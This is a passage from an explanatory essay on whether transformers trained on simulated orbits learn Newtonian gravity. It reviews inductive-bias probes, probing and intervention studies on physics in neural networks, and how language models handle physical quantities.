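The researchers then trained the network briefly to output the force on a planet instead of its position. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points and tested the network on the rest. A network that already calculated forces would only have had to learn to output them, but this network's force predictions were inaccurate.

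In a larger test, the network learned to output the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. Since a planet's own mass doesn't affect its orbit, the network could not have inferred it from the positions. The researchers therefore included two correct values from every test system in the training data, so that within each system only the distance still varied. Finally, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the network's outputs:

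| | Formula for the force (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the five formulas contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. The forces those three give can't vary by more than a factor of 1.9, although the range of distances in the simulated orbits could alone change the force by a factor of nearly 20,000.

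The table is good evidence that the network's outputs did not obey Newton's law, but weak evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaved as if it had a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one network's outputs on the same kind of system, and a program that searches for a formula in numbers that don't follow one may well return a different formula each time.

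The search program could find the right formula. When the researchers gave it forces from a simple method that had access to the true positions, velocities and masses, it recovered Newton's law for all five samples. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the movement of both bodies gives information about the masses. For this network, the search returned m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

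### What the network carries over to a new task

The force test is an example of a general method that Vafa and colleagues call an **inductive-bias probe**. A few examples always fit more than one rule, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to choose. A physicist who saw a few forces and distances, for instance, would try formulas based on masses and distances before stranger ones. The probe trains a network on many small, invented tasks and examines how it generalizes from the examples in each.

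The simplest version uses a walker on a line with five places. The network first learns to predict sequences of the moves left, right and stay. Starting from place 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at place 2. The researchers then give each place a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on 100 sequences, each paired with the label of its final place. If the network keeps track of the walker's place, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end at the same place, including ones it wasn't trained on. The researchers repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

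A transformer predicted only legal moves in this game, but it often failed to treat sequences with the same endpoint alike. It scored 0.48 on a measure of this, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78.

For the planets, each invented task was to output a weighted sum of the numbers that describe a planet's state, such as its position and velocity. The network often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in similar states, so it didn't extrapolate from the quantities that Newton's law uses.

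Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that networks instead learn only what they need to make their predictions. Kenneth Li and colleagues had found a representation of the board inside a network trained on records of games. Vafa and colleagues took a different type of network, already trained to predict the next move, and trained it further to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong. But the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one, so the network had learned enough about the board for its original task.

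The probe tests how a network uses its knowledge, so researchers don't have to find where the network stores it. But they have to specify in advance which principle they are looking for, and a poor result may depend on how they did the brief training.

### Three changes to the training

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had failed. They first examined how it represented space, because calculating a force requires the distance to the star. Dividing a coordinate into bins discards the fact that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, so the network has to learn this from data. The researchers measured how well the network's internal representation of the bins matched their true positions and found an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. In this representation, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points.

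Using more bins makes the map harder to learn. In small experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

They made three changes in their own networks. They replaced the bins with ordinary decimal coordinates, so that the network no longer had to learn a map. Small errors then built up in long forecasts until the planet fell into the star or flew away. To prevent this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could use. They then trained linear probes to read the force and the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity:

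| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to have used Kepler's method, and with two, something closer to Newton's. At numbers in between, the representation shifted steadily from one to the other. The network with 100 positions made better forecasts.

So transformers can represent a gravitational force, and the bins were part of the reason the earlier network didn't. But even with better coordinates, a network given a long history still tended to fit ellipses. The force could be read precisely from the network only when Liu and colleagues cut that history to two positions, which they chose because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. That was a large hint, and a researcher looking for an unknown law would not know which hint to give.

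The task was also easier than the original because every simulated star had the same mass. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the network didn't have to learn how mass affects it. Liu and colleagues used a probe to read the force, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to output it from a few examples, so a network might pass the first test and fail the second.

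Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, used the second test on a similar network, keeping the bins and the long history. After the network was briefly trained on 25 correct forces per orbit, the average agreement between the predicted and true directions was 0.34, where 1 is perfect and 0 means a right angle. The best of nine versions reached 0.54. It used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own representation of each body would change. Its agreement fell to 0.41 when the researchers doubled the star's mass without retraining it.

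An agreement of 0.54 is poor, because the force always points straight at the star, and a network can get that right without learning the law of gravity. Christou and colleagues trained the best version only once, so even the size of the improvement is uncertain. Another of their networks made the most accurate forecasts under ordinary conditions but was not the best at learning forces, which again suggests that accurate forecasting does not guarantee a useful representation of force.

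### Why a readable quantity may be unused

A probe can read a quantity from a network's activity even if the network never uses it. Researchers can test whether the network uses the quantity by altering it inside the network and seeing whether the output changes.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested whether a network that predicts a pendulum's next position and speed uses the pendulum's energy. A probe could read the energy from the network's activity with an R² of 1.00. They replaced the part of the activity that encoded energy with the value from another pendulum. If the network used energy, its prediction should have shifted in line with the new value, but the correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01. For a simulated orbit, the probe's R² was 0.80 and the correlation was −0.02.

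The network didn't need to calculate energy to predict the pendulum's motion, because it already had the angle and speed, which determine what happens next. But energy depends on the same two numbers, so a probe could still recover it from the network's activity. Similarly, someone could work out a driver's average speed from a diary of distances and times, even if the driver had never calculated it.

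Altering a quantity inside a network is also an imperfect test, because the network may store the quantity in several places, and changing one copy leaves the others intact, as Liao and Cao acknowledge. When they added a new output that depended on energy, the same alteration changed that output strongly, with a correlation of 0.97. They present this as evidence that the training goal determines whether a network uses energy. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because they had trained the new output to extract energy from the same activity they were altering.

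Altering a network's internal activity can change its output. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), researchers found the activity in three video generators that encoded which way a ball was rolling. Pushing that activity towards "right" made some left-rolling balls roll right. *Physics Steering* (2025) reports similar control over swirling and diffusion in a network trained on physical simulations.

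A network can predict badly even when a probe can read a quantity from it perfectly and the network uses that quantity. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) took an exact simulator of a pole balanced on a cart and added errors to its predictions of motion. A probe could still read the state perfectly, but a controller that planned with the simulator did worse. They also tested three kinds of learned world model on very simple tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. Some controllers earned high scores although their world models predicted badly. LeWM, which learns by predicting features of the next observation, roughly as LeCun recommends, did not predict accurately enough to solve the tasks. World models trained on observations can therefore also fail to learn simple dynamics.

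### Physical quantities inside language models

Researchers have used both methods on models trained on text. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the orbit experiments because it compares a correct calculation with a shortcut. The study tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The reliable method is to convert both lengths to one unit and compare them. A shortcut is to treat the numbers and the units as separate clues. Here 110 is larger than 1.2, which favours the first length, but a metre is larger than a centimetre, which favours the second.

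The models made most of their mistakes when the two quantities were close in size, where the clues (which number is larger and which unit is larger) tend to conflict. When the longer length was less than about 1.6 times the shorter, these two clues accounted for 76% of the variation in how strongly one small model, Qwen3-4B, favoured each answer. The true difference in length accounted for only 2%, partly because this difference hardly varies among such close pairs.

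Sasaki and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity. Changing the parts that encoded the difference between the numbers or between the units affected the answers more than changing the parts that encoded each quantity on a common scale. So the models mostly combined rough clues instead of converting units. This resembles how models weighed distance against the need for the car in the car-wash question. But the models comparing lengths had to answer immediately, and a model that first wrote "1.2 m is 120 cm" would have no difficulty.

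*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) changed irrelevant details in textbook physics problems. In one problem, a 2-kilogram object moves at 6 metres per second, and the question also gives the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5-7B correctly gave the kinetic energy as 36 joules whatever the floor area, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by nearly two-thirds when the area rose from 10 to 80 square metres. In half of the 140 sets of problems, changing an irrelevant detail lowered the probability of the right answer by at least 39%. The effect was largest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer.

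They traced the effect to four attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text. In 20 sets of problems that showed the effect strongly, removing these heads more than cancelled it on average, while random changes of the same size removed about 2% of it. This is good evidence that the heads were involved, though removing them did more than restore normal behaviour. So a model can apply the right formula while part of its computation responds to a number that isn't in the formula.

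The most favourable evidence comes from Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*. They gave Qwen3-14B a short description of three masses joined by springs, followed by a list of their positions, and the model predicted how one of them would move. Its forecasts improved with longer lists. Some of its internal activity correlated with the system's energy, which the prompt never stated, and these correlations also grew stronger with longer lists. When forecasts succeeded, the activity that correlated most with energy also tended to contribute most to the predicted digits.

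Song and colleagues estimated those contributions mathematically and did not alter the activity, because they thought it was unclear how to change it so as to steer a continuous quantity such as energy. Liao and Cao's pendulum shows why altering the activity would still be worth trying. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) provides similar reason for caution about language models. In six of them, a probe could read a running count at every depth tested, but the answer never transferred when only that part of the activity was transplanted, although it did when the model's whole final state was.

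Interpreting probe results also requires accounting for what the text already states. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes on sentences such as "the watch is to the right of the radio" and used them to identify, from a Llama model's activity, which relation a sentence described. Each sentence states its relation outright, so representing that relation is far from inferring that a watch left at home is not at the repair shop.

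### How far the planets are a guide to language models

The orbit experiments show that a network can forecast almost perfectly without having learned the law behind its data. Fitting an ellipse was enough to predict the planets' motion, and with a long history available it gave better forecasts than calculating the force. This weakens the strongest form of Sutskever's argument, that predicting text well requires understanding the reality behind it.

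No star in the simulations lost half its mass, so training never penalised a network that would continue the same ellipse after such a loss. The text used to train a language model is far more varied. It covers planets, tides, rockets and falling stones, and a representation of gravity would help the model with all of them. It is unclear how much this variety matters, because a large network could also learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

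Language models' training data also includes textbooks that state Newton's law, so the models only need to recognise when it applies, not discover it. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting the sun, with the correct force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" without explaining what they were.

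Someone who guessed that the outcomes were gravitational forces could have solved the problem with very little calculation. In the published example, the planet's squared distance from the sun is about 728 at the third point, where the outcome is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, and about 657 at the last. Multiplying that outcome by 728/657 gives the answer, about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' results were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were wrong, though simpler than the orbit network's. The models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so this looks like another failure to use knowledge they had. But the test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

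Later results from NewtonBench are more encouraging. Even fairly small language models identified most of the simple altered laws when the task was explicitly to find a formula. The orbit network's failure is therefore not a reliable guide to what language models can do when they are told what to look for. It may be a better guide to how they handle the car-wash question, where they aren't told. Like the ellipse, the rule "walk if it is near" fits nearly all the ordinary cases.

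An inductive-bias probe could test this in an open model such as Olmo 3. Researchers could invent a label that depends only on whether an object that needs work is where the work will be done, then train the model on a few labelled stories about cars. If the model has a general representation of where objects are, it should also label stories about watches and bicycles correctly. The stories would have to vary in wording and distance so that the model couldn't infer the labels from a simpler clue.

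Language models can also write out their reasoning, which the orbit network could not. That network had to produce a force in a single step, and Sasaki and colleagues' models had to compare lengths without any working. A model that can write down F = Gm₁m₂/r² and calculate with it may get the right answer even if its immediate guess depends on shortcuts, and probes of a single moment's activity would miss this. But writing out the reasoning only helps if the model detects that there is something to work out. In Opper's test, most models recommended walking even though they had to give their reasoning.
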